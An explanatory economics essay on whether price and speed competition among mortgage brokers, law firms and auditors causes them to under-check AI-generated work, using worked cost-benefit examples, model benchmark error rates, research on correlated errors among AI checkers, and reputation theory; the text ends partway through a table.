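# Competition Among Intermediaries and the Checking of AI Output

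## What intermediaries do and what checking AI output involves

An intermediary is a firm or professional that takes a fee to prepare, arrange or vouch for something on which a third party relies. Mortgage brokers assemble loan applications for lenders, lawyers write briefs for judges, and auditors sign opinions on company accounts for investors who don't see the books. Many intermediaries now hand part of this work to AI systems, chiefly large language models, which produce fluent text and figures that are sometimes wrong. Checking and verification both refer here to the effort to find these errors before the work goes out, whether a person or another machine does it. Checking takes time and money, which a rival can save by skipping it.

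The worry is that competition on price and speed leads to under-checking, which means less checking than would minimise the combined burden on everyone of checking effort and harm from errors. If AI tools become more accurate, firms should check less, so evidence that brokers spend half as long on each file as they did three years ago is not enough to show under-checking.

### A loan file, a brief and an audit opinion

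A mortgage broker collects a borrower's payslips, bank statements and tax records, fills in an application, and sends the file to one or more lenders. In Canada the lender pays the broker. Allen, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Intermediaries in Selection Markets*, put the typical payment at 0.5% to 1.2% of the mortgage when the loan is made, sometimes with smaller fees later for as long as the borrower stays with that lender. On a $400,000 loan, the initial payment is $2,000 to $4,800, which the broker earns only if the loan goes through. The lender therefore relies on the file but pays the broker for completing the loan, not for the file's accuracy.

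Allen and colleagues studied Canadian insured mortgages from 2005 to 2007 and found that brokers' clients had lower incomes and credit scores than people who went straight to a bank branch, and took larger loans relative to the value of the house. This was mostly the borrowers' own preference, since they wanted bigger loans and used brokers to qualify for them. Brokers also got them lower rates, by about 0.23 percentage points. But brokers steered some clients. Without steering, 13.6% of brokers' clients would have chosen a different mortgage and saved an average of $34,196 in interest over the life of the loan. These findings matter for checking because many of these clients are probably close to the threshold for qualifying, where a modest error in stated income can decide the application, and because a borrower can take costly advice from a broker without noticing.

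If the income in the file is wrong, the lender or its mortgage insurer bears the loss on a default, and the borrower is left with payments they could never afford. The error surfaces when the borrower stops paying, perhaps years later, and may never surface if the borrower keeps up the payments or sells at a profit.

A lawyer's brief involves different incentives. The client pays for it, the judge relies on it, and the opposing side has to answer it. If it contains a fabricated citation, one to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist, the opposing lawyer and the court waste hours looking for the source, and the client may lose the motion. If nobody notices, a judge may rule on the basis of nonexistent law. Someone often notices within days or weeks, because the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to check citations and a database for doing so. Subtler errors last longer. A real case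 that does not support the brief's point will still turn up in a search, so someone has to read it to find the problem.

The company being audited pays the auditor, who tests a sample of its records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present its finances fairly in all material respects. Shareholders, banks and suppliers rely on that opinion, and they take the losses when it is wrong. Investors may have bought shares at an inflated price, for example, or creditors may have lent against assets that did not exist. A regulator's inspection or a whistleblower may expose an error, but often it comes out only in a cash crisis, after several years of clean opinions.

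The usual hope that careless firms will lose customers is weakest where the customer gains from the mistake. If a broker's software overstates a borrower's income, the borrower gets the house. If an auditor fails to question a company's revenue, its managers may get their bonuses. Neither the borrower nor the managers have much reason to switch to a more careful firm, at least in the short run. A litigant seldom gains from an error, because the opponent is waiting to find it.

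### Why the client cannot see the checking

Economists use the term credence good for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after buying it. For example, a patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether it was necessary. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated such markets with language models as both experts and customers. It describes the basic danger in the terms of the economists Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer, which is that experts know more than their customers and can exploit the difference. They can do too little, do too much, or charge for work they never did. An intermediary that skips a check but bills for a reviewed document both does too little and charges for work it never did.

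Checking is an extreme case because it leaves no trace in work that was already correct. A correct brief reads the same whether someone reviewed it for six hours or not at all. Errors do leave a trace, but a weak one. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the items in an AI draft are wrong and that a check catches four errors in five. A firm that checks everything delivers work with 1% of items wrong, and a firm that checks nothing delivers work with 5% wrong. Suppose also that the client examines ten items and can recognise every error on sight, which real clients can't do. All ten items will be correct about 90% of the time at the careful firm and about 60% of the time at the careless one. A client who started at even odds and saw ten correct items should now put the odds at roughly 60:40 that the firm is careful. That is not much to go on when the careless firm charges a fifth less.

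Price competition does not solve this by itself, at least in theory. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) uses a standard model in which self-interested experts compete for customers on price. The model predicts a total market income of 12 in the experiment's units when no institution restrains the experts, and 24 under a liability rule that stops them from supplying too little. The payoffs are stylised, so the size of the gap means nothing outside the model, but the loss of value despite price competition does carry over.

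Third parties sometimes see more than the client does. A court can look up a citation in a minute or two, and a lender can call an employer at greater expense, but a shareholder cannot recount a company's inventory.

### Whose AI made the error

People often use "AI error" for three different failures, and a count of one is poor evidence about the others.

In the simplest case, a firm passes on a mistake made by its own AI. The broker's software reads a monthly income of $6,400 as $8,400, the lawyer's drafting tool supplies a fabricated citation, or the auditor's tool misstates the term of a lease. The firm can catch these mistakes by comparing the output with the source document, such as the payslip, the published judgment or the lease.

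Comparing the file with the client's documents does not help when AI forged or altered one of those documents. If a bank statement shows a balance the account never held and the file repeats that balance, the two will match. Accepting such a document is a failure to check AI output, but the output is not the firm's own, and a broker who typed every figure by hand would be just as exposed. The only reliable check is source verification, which means confirming a fact with the body that holds the record, such as the bank, employer, tax office or court database, rather than from a document the client supplied.

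A firm may also use AI as the checker, and the AI can miss errors from any source, including human mistakes. For example, screening software may pass a doctored payslip, or a tool that reads every entry in a ledger may fail to flag a false one. A message that no problems were found looks the same whether the checker worked well or badly, and if one model both wrote and reviewed the draft, it may repeat its own mistake. A firm can measure how good its checker is by planting known errors and counting how many it catches. Without that count, the firm's records show that it checked every item but give an outsider little evidence of how well.

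The distinction matters to anyone who suspects that competition is causing bad loans. Cheap image tools can put more forged payslips into circulation, and bad loans will then rise even if every broker is as careful as before. An observer who blamed competition among brokers would be wrong about the cause and would probably choose the wrong remedy. Both failures can also occur in a single file, as when an AI screening tool passes an AI forgery, so a case count needs to record both.

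### How often current models are wrong

All this matters partly because models still make mistakes as of late 2026, though some make far more than others.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions in fields that include law and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals to answer. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for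 Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

An intermediary instead needs to know how likely an answer is to be wrong when the model gives one. The published scores allow a rough calculation of this if partial answers are ignored.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | at least 68% | at most 19% | at most 22% |
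| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 4% |

The accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is inferred from its ranking. Artificial Analysis ranks it behind only Claude Fable 5.2, so it is presumably ahead of the older Fable 5.1, which scored 68%. The figure for Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones.

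On these questions, about one answer in five from GPT-6.2 Astra or Opus 5.5 was wrong, compared with about one in 24 from Argon. But Argon gave no full answer to about half the questions. A firm that switches to Argon will therefore have fewer errors to find but will have to answer more questions by other means. A firm in a hurry may prefer a model that always gives some answer.

These percentages are benchmark results, not error rates from a working brokerage or law office. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, models get one attempt at each of 3,000 questions, without tools such as web search. The current version of the benchmark also leaves out questions that had become too easy. The task is easier for a professional tool that can search a database, and a separate literature covers error rates for legal research tools.

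Measured hallucination rates vary widely with the test. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, while Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model on its own benchmark. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that OpenAI's figure fell to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%. OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes and ordinary noise between test runs. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. A firm that takes its error rate from a vendor's announcement is taking it on trust, much as its own clients do, and would do better to measure errors on its own files.

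It would also need to measure them more than once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when models had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Given several attempts, all five could solve at least one question in every family, so they had the ability but did not apply it every time.

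The sample is biased toward hard questions because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once. Routine clerical work should go better. But the gap between the two measures suggests that small software trials can be misleading. A broker who likes a new tool's results on a handful of files has seen something close to the single-try figure. If a loan file held thirty separate facts and the tool got each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors, only about 40% of files would be entirely correct. In practice errors cluster, so the share would be higher, though still far below 97%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the study, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. That is a bad sign for tools that read photographed payslips, although reading a payslip is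 a different task from counting mugs.

### The order of judgement

Errors on this scale make some checking worthwhile in all three markets, but they do not show that firms check too little, or that competition is the cause if they do. The first step is to calculate how much checking a single firm with no rivals would pay for, given the cost of a check, the chance of an error and what the firm stands to lose. That amount is often too little even without competition. The next step is to add rivals, who can reduce checking by cutting prices or racing to deliver, or increase it by giving clients somewhere better to go. Since theory allows both, the third step is to test whether rivalry is the cause, as opposed to cheaper AI, better forgeries or inexperience. The facts of a particular market, such as how its errors come to light, who bears the losses and how soon, matter much only after that.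 The remedy comes last because it depends on all the earlier steps. A heavier penalty, for instance, will do little in a market where nobody traces errors back to the firm.

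## Calculating how much checking one firm will pay for

Take a law firm with no rivals that must decide whether to check one citation in an AI-drafted brief. The check costs c, mostly the time someone spends opening the case and reading enough of it to see whether it supports the point. The citation is wrong with probability e, and a check catches a wrong one with probability d, so a check prevents an error with probability e × d. Preventing the error saves the firm money only if somebody would otherwise have traced it back. That happens with probability p, and it costs the firm L in refunds, penalties and lost work. The firm therefore checks when

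c < e × d × p × L.

The opponent, the court and the client suffer from an uncaught error whether or not anyone traces it. If H is the harm it does to everyone, checking is worthwhile for everyone together when

c < e × d × H.

The formulas differ only in that H replaces p × L. The firm checks too little when c lies between the two results, because the check is then worth its cost to everyone taken together but not to the firm.

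### A worked citation

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a citation costs $30, 1% of the AI's citations are wrong, and a check catches 95% of the wrong ones. Each uncaught error does $6,000 of harm overall and has a 30% chance of costing the firm $5,000. The firm would gain 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.30 × $5,000 = $14.25 from a $30 check, so it skips the check. Everyone together would gain 0.01 × 0.95 × $6,000 = $57, so the check should happen.

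The firm would start checking if L rose to about $10,500 or if p rose to about 63%. Smaller increases have no effect on checking in this example. A new penalty that raised L from $5,000 to $9,000 would raise the firm's gain from checking to $25.65, but the firm would still skip the check and occasionally pay the larger penalty. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) reach a related result in a model of who should pay when AI systems hallucinate. They find that making the operator liable can be desirable only if it induces the operator to monitor.

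The same numbers give two break-even error rates. This firm checks voluntarily only if more than about 2.1% of citations are wrong, but checking is worthwhile for everyone combined if more than about 0.53% are wrong. The firm checks too little when the error rate is between those two figures.

### When less checking is the right answer

Now let the AI improve until only 0.3% of its citations are wrong. The gain to everyone from a check falls to 0.003 × 0.95 × $6,000 = $17.10, which is less than $30, so skipping the check is efficient. Suppose a court rule had forced the firm to check everything at the old error rate, and the court now drops the rule. For 10,000 citations the figures are:

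| AI error rate | Policy | Errors delivered | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Check all | 5 | $307,500 | $330,000 |
| 1% | Check none | 100 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| 0.3% | Check all | 1.5 | $302,250 | $309,000 |
| 0.3% | Check none | 30 | $45,000 | $180,000 |

Delivered errors rise sixfold, from 5 to 30, when the firm stops checking. Yet the total cost falls from $330,000 to $180,000, because the firm no longer spends $300,000 a year looking for very few mistakes. The second row does show under-checking, since the firm saves $157,500 by skipping checks but leaves everyone together $270,000 worse off. Neither a rise in errors nor a fall in checking is therefore a reliable sign of under-checking, and an investigator needs estimates of e, d, c and H to identify it.

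The firm also needs evidence that its error rate is that low. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies a standard sampling rule. A firm can be 95% confident that its error rate is below some threshold if it finds no errors in a sample of roughly 3 divided by that threshold. For a threshold of 0.53%, that is about 570 citations, or $17,000 of checking. If the true rate is 0.3%, a sample of 570 will usually contain an error or two, so the firm should plan for a larger sample. Even a sample several times that size would cost much less than checking everything for a year.

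One objection is that adding up expected costs is the wrong test where errors do serious harm. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that in such fields people's tolerance depends on the absolute number of consequential failures, which increases if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. The arithmetic is right. If cheap drafting took the firm from 10,000 citations to 40,000, it would deliver 120 errors at the new rate, more than the 100 it would have delivered unchecked at the old rate and volume. Whether the firm would then be wrong to skip checks depends on H, the harm from each error. If the harm per error is the same at 120 bad citations as at 30, skipping checks is still the right choice. If judges respond by distrusting every brief, each extra error does more harm than the last, and checking becomes worthwhile again once H passes about $10,500. I think the objection is best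 read as a warning against treating H as fixed while volume multiplies.

### How long to look, and what to buy

A reviewer can also skim. Lijo models checking as a search in which finding an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. Searching is worth the time only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a reviewer who counts everyone's time searches longer when the AI is worse, and stops once the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%.

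So the delivered error rate is the same whether the AI gets 2% or 20% of drafts wrong. A better model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce delivered errors until it is good enough to leave unchecked. A firm that bears only a quarter of the later cost, as in the citation example, would stop checking at about 3.6% and deliver roughly four times as many errors, even though its records might show that someone reviewed every draft.

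Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, a Claude model asked to check the nine figures in each short financial brief against company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours, which makes a full check worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it mostly checked nothing at 2%, checked everything in 54% of cases at 5%, and always checked everything from 10% up. Then Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of work later. This is a single model following time estimates written into its prompt, so the result is weak evidence about people,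 but firms do configure AI reviewers this way, and a firm that gives its reviewer a vendor's understated error rate should expect less checking.

Firms also decide how much to invest in the ability to check at all. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give each firm a verification budget, B, and assume that it checks a task only if doing so costs less than B. The firm chooses the budget that minimises its spending on verification plus its expected liability for unverified work. At the best budget, B*,

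C′(B*) = ℓ × (1 − τ) × Lₐ × sᵥ′(B*).

The left side is the cost of a slightly larger budget, and the right side is the liability it removes. Priced liability, ℓ, is the part of the harm that reaches the firm's accounts, and it corresponds to p × L in the citation example. The term 1 − τ measures how far the AI's work departs from what people wanted, much like e. Lₐ is the volume of AI work, and sᵥ′ is the extra share of it that a larger budget makes checkable. The budget rises with priced liability and volume, and falls as the AI gets better. If priced liability approaches zero, the budget shrinks to the lowest feasible level.

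Volume does not affect the rule for a single citation, because twice as many citations need twice as many $30 checks. It matters in Catalini and colleagues' condition, where the spending is fixed, so that condition fits things a firm buys once, such as a database or a trained review team. Suppose a $60,000 tool catches half the wrong citations at almost no extra cost per citation. At a 1% error rate, it saves the firm $7.50 per citation and saves everyone combined $30. The firm buys it if it handles more than 8,000 citations a year, but the combined savings exceed its price above 2,000. A small practice can therefore check too little because it handles too few citations to justify the purchase.

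Catalini and colleagues also make the cost of a check, c, depend on the reviewer's wage, how long the truth takes to emerge, and the stock of human experience. If AI takes over the junior work through which people learn to spot errors, c rises later, but a firm deciding whether to check today's citation has little reason to consider that increase. They sketch this part of the theory without estimating it from data, so it gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

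### Keeping a reviewer attentive

So far we have assumed that $30 buys a real check, but a manager can't easily see whether a reviewer read the case or just clicked "approved". Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem. When AI errors are rare, a reviewer spends nearly all their effort on output that was already correct, and the pay needed to keep them careful rises sharply. A firm may then limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers engaged. Dell'Acqua's earlier paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models the same tension between accurate AI and human effort.

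Suppose a reviewer values the effort of reading the case at $10, and the firm pays a bonus for every citation that turns out to be correct. If 1% of citations are wrong and careful reading catches 95% of those errors, reading raises the chance of the bonus by only 0.95 percentage points. The bonus would have to be about $1,050 per citation to make the effort worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.3%, it would have to be about $3,500.

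Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay is a simple sum of rewards for correct items and the reviewer is neutral about risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/e. Other formulas may slow this growth, but no scheme that bases pay only on accuracy can stop it. The proof assumes that pay never goes below zero, so the firm cannot fine a careless reviewer. In practice, firms can fire people and many reviewers take pride in their work, which is presumably why no firm pays $1,050 per citation. But both incentives weaken when a careless reviewer can go months without a visible mistake.

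Most of that bonus is a transfer from the firm to the reviewer, since the effort costs only $10. So a firm may refuse to pay for careful checking even if it is liable for the full $6,000 of harm from every error.

Planted errors might help, because they can motivate a reviewer as well as measure the reviewer's accuracy, as Yin and colleagues show. If the firm plants a known error in 5% of citations and pays about $210 for each one the reviewer finds, careful reading is worth the reviewer's $10 of effort. The expected bonus is only $10 per citation, however good the AI becomes. The planted errors have to look like natural ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore the rest. The firm also has to remove any that reviewers miss before the brief goes out.

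### When the office is busy

A busy reviewer's time costs a firm more than their salary, because other jobs wait while they read. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes this delay in a model where AI drafts queue for human attention. The reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the risk of an error from signs such as vague citations or missing calculations, and examines only those whose risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold equals the congestion cost of the reviewer's time, divided by the product of their skill at finding errors and the loss from an escaped one.

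As risky drafts become more common in the worked example, reviews take longer and the queue grows. The firm becomes more selective about what it checks, and the threshold for review rises from a 10.6% risk of error to 32.9%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong would therefore be reviewed in the first setting but sent out unchecked in the second.

The higher threshold isn't necessarily under-checking, because delay also harms the clients who are waiting. With the staff fixed for the week, it may be the best anyone can do. But the firm chose its staffing by comparing wages with its own losses, so under-checking is more likely to come from the hiring decision than from the reviewer's behaviour on a bad Friday.

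Earlier shortcuts also cause some of the delay, because errors that escape can return to the same team as rework. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average human time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 hours, but tasks wait longer at low and moderate workloads because an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it.

### When the alternative is doing the work by hand

The rule compares checking AI output with not checking it, but a professional can also reject the AI draft and do the job personally. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses among manual work, delegation with checking, and delegation without checking. The worker usually uses one of these entirely instead of mixing them, so a small change in the worker's ability or in the AI can cause an abrupt switch.

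A better AI can also make the work worse. In the default example, a worker doing the job by hand succeeds 75% of the time, gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Suppose the effort of manual work takes 2 points off the worker's payoff, and the worker is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, manual work is worth 2.5 points to the worker and unchecked delegation 2.4, so they do the job by hand. If the AI improves to 65%, delegation is worth 3.1 points, so the worker delegates and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. This happens without anyone being biased or mistaken, because the worker bears less of the loss from failure than the employer does.

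Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, finds a similar jump in a model of academic peer review, where reviewers' effort collapses once AI passes a critical level of capability. Gradual improvement in AI could therefore cause a sudden fall in checking even if competition doesn't change.

There is less evidence that this happens in practice. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with records from one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and got every finding right in 15 cases (39.5%), compared with 17 (44.7%) without it. The AI alone got every finding right in 14 (36.8%). These 38 cases are far too few to show a decline in accuracy.

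### Whether AI checkers solve the problem

The obvious solution to an expensive check is a cheaper one. Suppose an AI checker costs 50 cents per citation and catches half of the wrong ones. At a 1% error rate, it saves the firm $7.50 per citation, so a firm that refused a $30 check would buy this one. Delivered errors would fall from 100 per 10,000 citations to 50 without any increase in penalties. I think this is a strong argument, and it holds even if the checker is quite bad. A checker that caught only a tenth of the errors would still save the firm $1.50 per citation for 50 cents.

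A firm that overestimates how many errors its checker catches can drop a human check that was worth having. If the checker catches half the errors, 0.5% of citations are still wrong, and a $30 human check would be worth $28.50 to everyone, so skipping it is fine. If the checker catches only a tenth, 0.9% are still wrong and the human check is worth $51.30. The firm therefore needs to know how many of the author's errors the checker catches. This may be far fewer than the checker's general accuracy suggests, because the two models may share blind spots.

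Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much the errors of AI judges overlapped when the judges were asked which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from five open models provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges would have. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. That correlation implies that a checker that is right 92% of the time will catch about 40% of the errors of an equally accurate model, because it will also be wrong on the rest.

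By the same arithmetic, a much weaker open model would catch roughly 55% of a leading model's errors, since it makes mistakes on different items. But it would also raise false alarms on about a third of the correct items, and someone would have to deal with those. These figures are only a guide to the size of the problem, because choosing between two answers differs from checking a loan file.

The evidence is mixed on whether buying the checker from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found roughly as much overlap between leading models from different companies as between those from the same company. A cheaper kind of checker doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found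 that the errors of specialised scoring models were correlated with those of general language models.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested combinations of reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%, so even the best-known remedy for blind spots missed more than two errors in five. The mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the outside model, which may have been the better reviewer. The models are also at least a generation old, and planted errors cannot show whether a model overlooks the kind of mistake it makes itself.

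Catalini and colleagues conclude that AI checking creates false confidence, but their conclusion depends on an assumed large penalty for correlated errors. Naito replies to the idea that a probabilistic checker must itself be verified. The checker does need verification, but not on every item. A firm can audit a sample of what the checker passed, which also catches errors that no one thought to plant.

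In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors it missed came from reviews that never looked at such a line. A checker that verifies sources, for example by looking up a citation in a court database, relies on something outside both models, so their shared blind spots matter much less. A checker that reads a draft and judges whether the argument seems sound has no such outside source. AI should therefore reduce under-checking most where a reliable record exists and the tool must consult it, and least where the check is a matter of judgement.

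### Mistakes that reverse the answer

People who apply the rule often use an average error rate, which gives the wrong answer if the firm can tell which citations are more likely to be wrong. Suppose nine citations in ten are routine, with 0.2% wrong, and the tenth concerns an obscure point, where 8.2% are wrong. Checking an obscure citation is worth about $117 to the firm, so it will do that unprompted. Checking a routine one is worth only $11.40 to everyone, so nobody should do it. The average error rate of 1% would suggest instead that the firm checks nothing and that everyone would like it to check everything. If the firm checks only the obscure citations, the total cost per 10,000 citations falls to about $163,000, roughly half the cost of checking them all.

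People leave out d just as often, usually by counting reviews as if each one worked. If a tired reviewer catches 40% of errors, the $30 check is worth $24 to everyone combined at a 1% error rate, so a rule requiring more such checks would waste money, and the firm needs a better check. The firm may not see this in its own error log because, as Naito points out, an institution observes only the errors it detects. If 10,000 citations contain 100 errors and the catch rate falls from 95% to 40%, the logged errors fall from 95 to 40. A manager reading the log would probably conclude that the AI had improved, even though the errors that reach the court had risen from 5 to 60.

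A subtler mistake is to count a fine as social harm. A fine affects what the firm does, so it belongs in L, but it only transfers money from the firm to the state, so it does not belong in H. Suppose the whole $5,000 in the citation example were a fine, and an analyst added it to the $6,000 of harm. At the improved error rate of 0.3%, a check would appear to be worth $31.35 to society instead of $17.10. That exceeds the $30 cost of a check, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the firm should not have stopped checking.

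## Working out whether competition lowers or raises checking

A firm with no rivals also skips checks that don't pay, as the law firm in the citation example did. So the fact that competing firms skip checks is not by itself evidence that competition lowers checking. Rivals matter only if they change what the firm loses from a traced error (L), the chance that someone traces one (p), the cost of a check (c), or the reward for finishing early.

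*Competition and Errors in Breaking News* (Shahanaghi, 2022) starts from the same point in a model of newsrooms. An outlet with no competitors still publishes unconfirmed stories if the penalty for a false one is smaller than the value of the audience it attracts. Readers can't tell at the time whether the outlet confirmed a story, so it can profit from their trust even when it hasn't. The outlet would earn more if it could commit to publishing only confirmed stories, because readers would trust it fully. Competition can make this problem worse.

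### What the firm loses when a client leaves

The $30 check, the $5,000 penalty and the other numbers from the citation example stay the same, but the firm can now also lose the profit it would have made on the client's later work. If the client has nowhere else to go, a traced error costs the firm only the penalty. If a few rivals enter, and the client would otherwise have sent ten more jobs at a margin of $1,000 each, the error costs the firm another $10,000. If many rivals enter and price cuts reduce the margin to $200 a job, the firm loses only $2,000 in future profit on top of the penalty.

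| Market | Future margin at stake | L | Value of the check to the firm | Does the firm check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals, client cannot leave | $0 | $5,000 | $14.25 | No |
| A few rivals | $10,000 | $15,000 | $42.75 | Yes |
| Many rivals | $2,000 | $7,000 | $19.95 | No |

The check is worth $57 to everyone combined, so the firm checks too little in the markets with no rivals and with many. Competition raises checking when it lets the client switch to another firm, and lowers it when it leaves the firm with little to lose. A study would therefore find that competition raises checking if it compared only the first two markets, and that competition lowers checking if it compared only the last two.

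When a firm loses a client, most of that client's business moves to another firm, so the lost margin belongs in L but not in H, the harm to everyone. Large margins can therefore also produce too much checking. At the improved error rate of 0.3%, a check is worth only $17.10 to everyone combined, but a firm with more than about $30,000 of future margin at stake would still pay $30 for it.

The result for the firm with no rivals depends on clients being unable to do without the service, but some can, for example by settling a lawsuit or postponing a house purchase. If such clients would leave after an error, a monopolist with high margins has more to lose than a firm with rivals. With $20,000 at stake, the check is worth $71.25 to the monopolist. New rivals would cut its margins, which in this case can only reduce checking. An investigator should therefore ask what dissatisfied clients did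 before the rivals arrived.

### How large the margin has to be

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explain why checking stops when margins disappear. In their model, no court enforces sellers' promises, but buyers share information perfectly, so a seller that cheats one buyer can never again sell anyone a product whose quality buyers can't inspect in advance. Even so, sellers cheat at the perfectly competitive price, which only just covers the cost of good work. At that price, an honest seller has no future profit to lose, while cheating brings an immediate gain. Sellers maintain quality only if the price is high enough that the future profits they would lose by cheating exceed that gain.

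Klein and Leffler also explain how quality can survive free entry. Firms may compete by spending on things they cannot resell, such as advertising, until their overall return is no better than normal. A firm that has spent this money still loses income from it when a client leaves, so low reported profits are weak evidence that the firm has nothing to lose. An investigator needs to know the margin on the next job, excluding sunk costs.

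Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treats the higher price as a firm's repayment for building its reputation. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an earlier version, derives the smallest margin that keeps a firm honest:

margin = r × (cost of good work − cost of the worst work the firm can sell).

Here r is the interest rate over one period, and buyers learn the quality of a job by the next period. If poor work saves $600 on each job and r is 10%, the firm needs a margin of $60. If buyers take four periods to find out, the required margin rises to about $278, because the firm can collect the full price for poor work in the meantime. The required margin also rises if buyers often fail to notice poor quality, and falls if a legal minimum standard reduces what the firm can save by cheating.

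By the same reasoning, the firm in the citation example needs about $5,500 of future margin at stake, on top of the $5,000 penalty it already faces, before it will check. If the client sends one brief a month and the firm discounts future profit by 1% a month, a margin of about $55 per brief is enough. If the client sends one brief a year and the firm discounts by 12% a year, the margin has to be about $660. If the monthly client also has a 5% chance each month of leaving for unrelated reasons, the required margin rises from $55 to about $330. Competition that makes clients more likely to leave can therefore reduce checking even if prices don't change.

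### Why some competition can help

Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, shows how having rivals can give a firm a reason to protect its reputation. The argument starts from a problem that Bengt Holmström identified. Suppose a monopolist always works hard. Over time its customers become convinced that it is a good firm, so they put an occasional bad result down to luck. The monopolist then loses almost nothing by slacking, so it stops working hard.

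Competition solves this problem because a customer needs to know only whether a firm is better than the alternatives. In the simplest version of Hörner's model, customers leave after a single bad result, so only firms that have never had one stay in business. Good firms work hard to avoid a bad result, though some have one anyway through bad luck.

Hörner also explains why competition might not eliminate the margin. Customers will leave a firm that cuts its price if they believe the lower price gives it no reason to work hard. Prices start low, rise as a firm's record lengthens, and eventually include a premium for quality, even though a new firm expects no profit over its lifetime. This can work for a law firm whose clients distrust a cheap brief, but it works less well for a mortgage broker paid by the lender, because the borrower sees no price to draw conclusions from.

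The argument also depends on customers noticing bad results, which clients of intermediaries find hard to do. The citation example represents this as a 30% chance of tracing an error. If that chance fell to 10%, the check would be worth only $14.25 to the firm with a few rivals, so it would stop checking despite the $10,000 at stake.

Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, combines both effects in one model, where one firm chooses its quality each period and its rivals always do good work. Customers learn the quality only after they buy, and if they catch the firm doing poor work, they never trust it again. Rivals reduce the profit from having a good reputation, but they also reduce the profit from having a bad reputation and the immediate gain from cheating. More competition can therefore strengthen or weaken the firm's incentive to do good work, depending on how quickly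 each falls.

Putting numbers into Bar-Isaac's formulas gives a case in which both directions appear. Suppose good work costs 10% of the most that any buyer would pay, poor work costs nothing and scores 80% as high on quality, and the firms' services are close substitutes. The firm values each period's profit at half that of the period before. In arbitrary units of profit, the results are:

| Rivals | Immediate gain from poor work | Later loss | Does the firm do good work? |
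|---|---|---|---|
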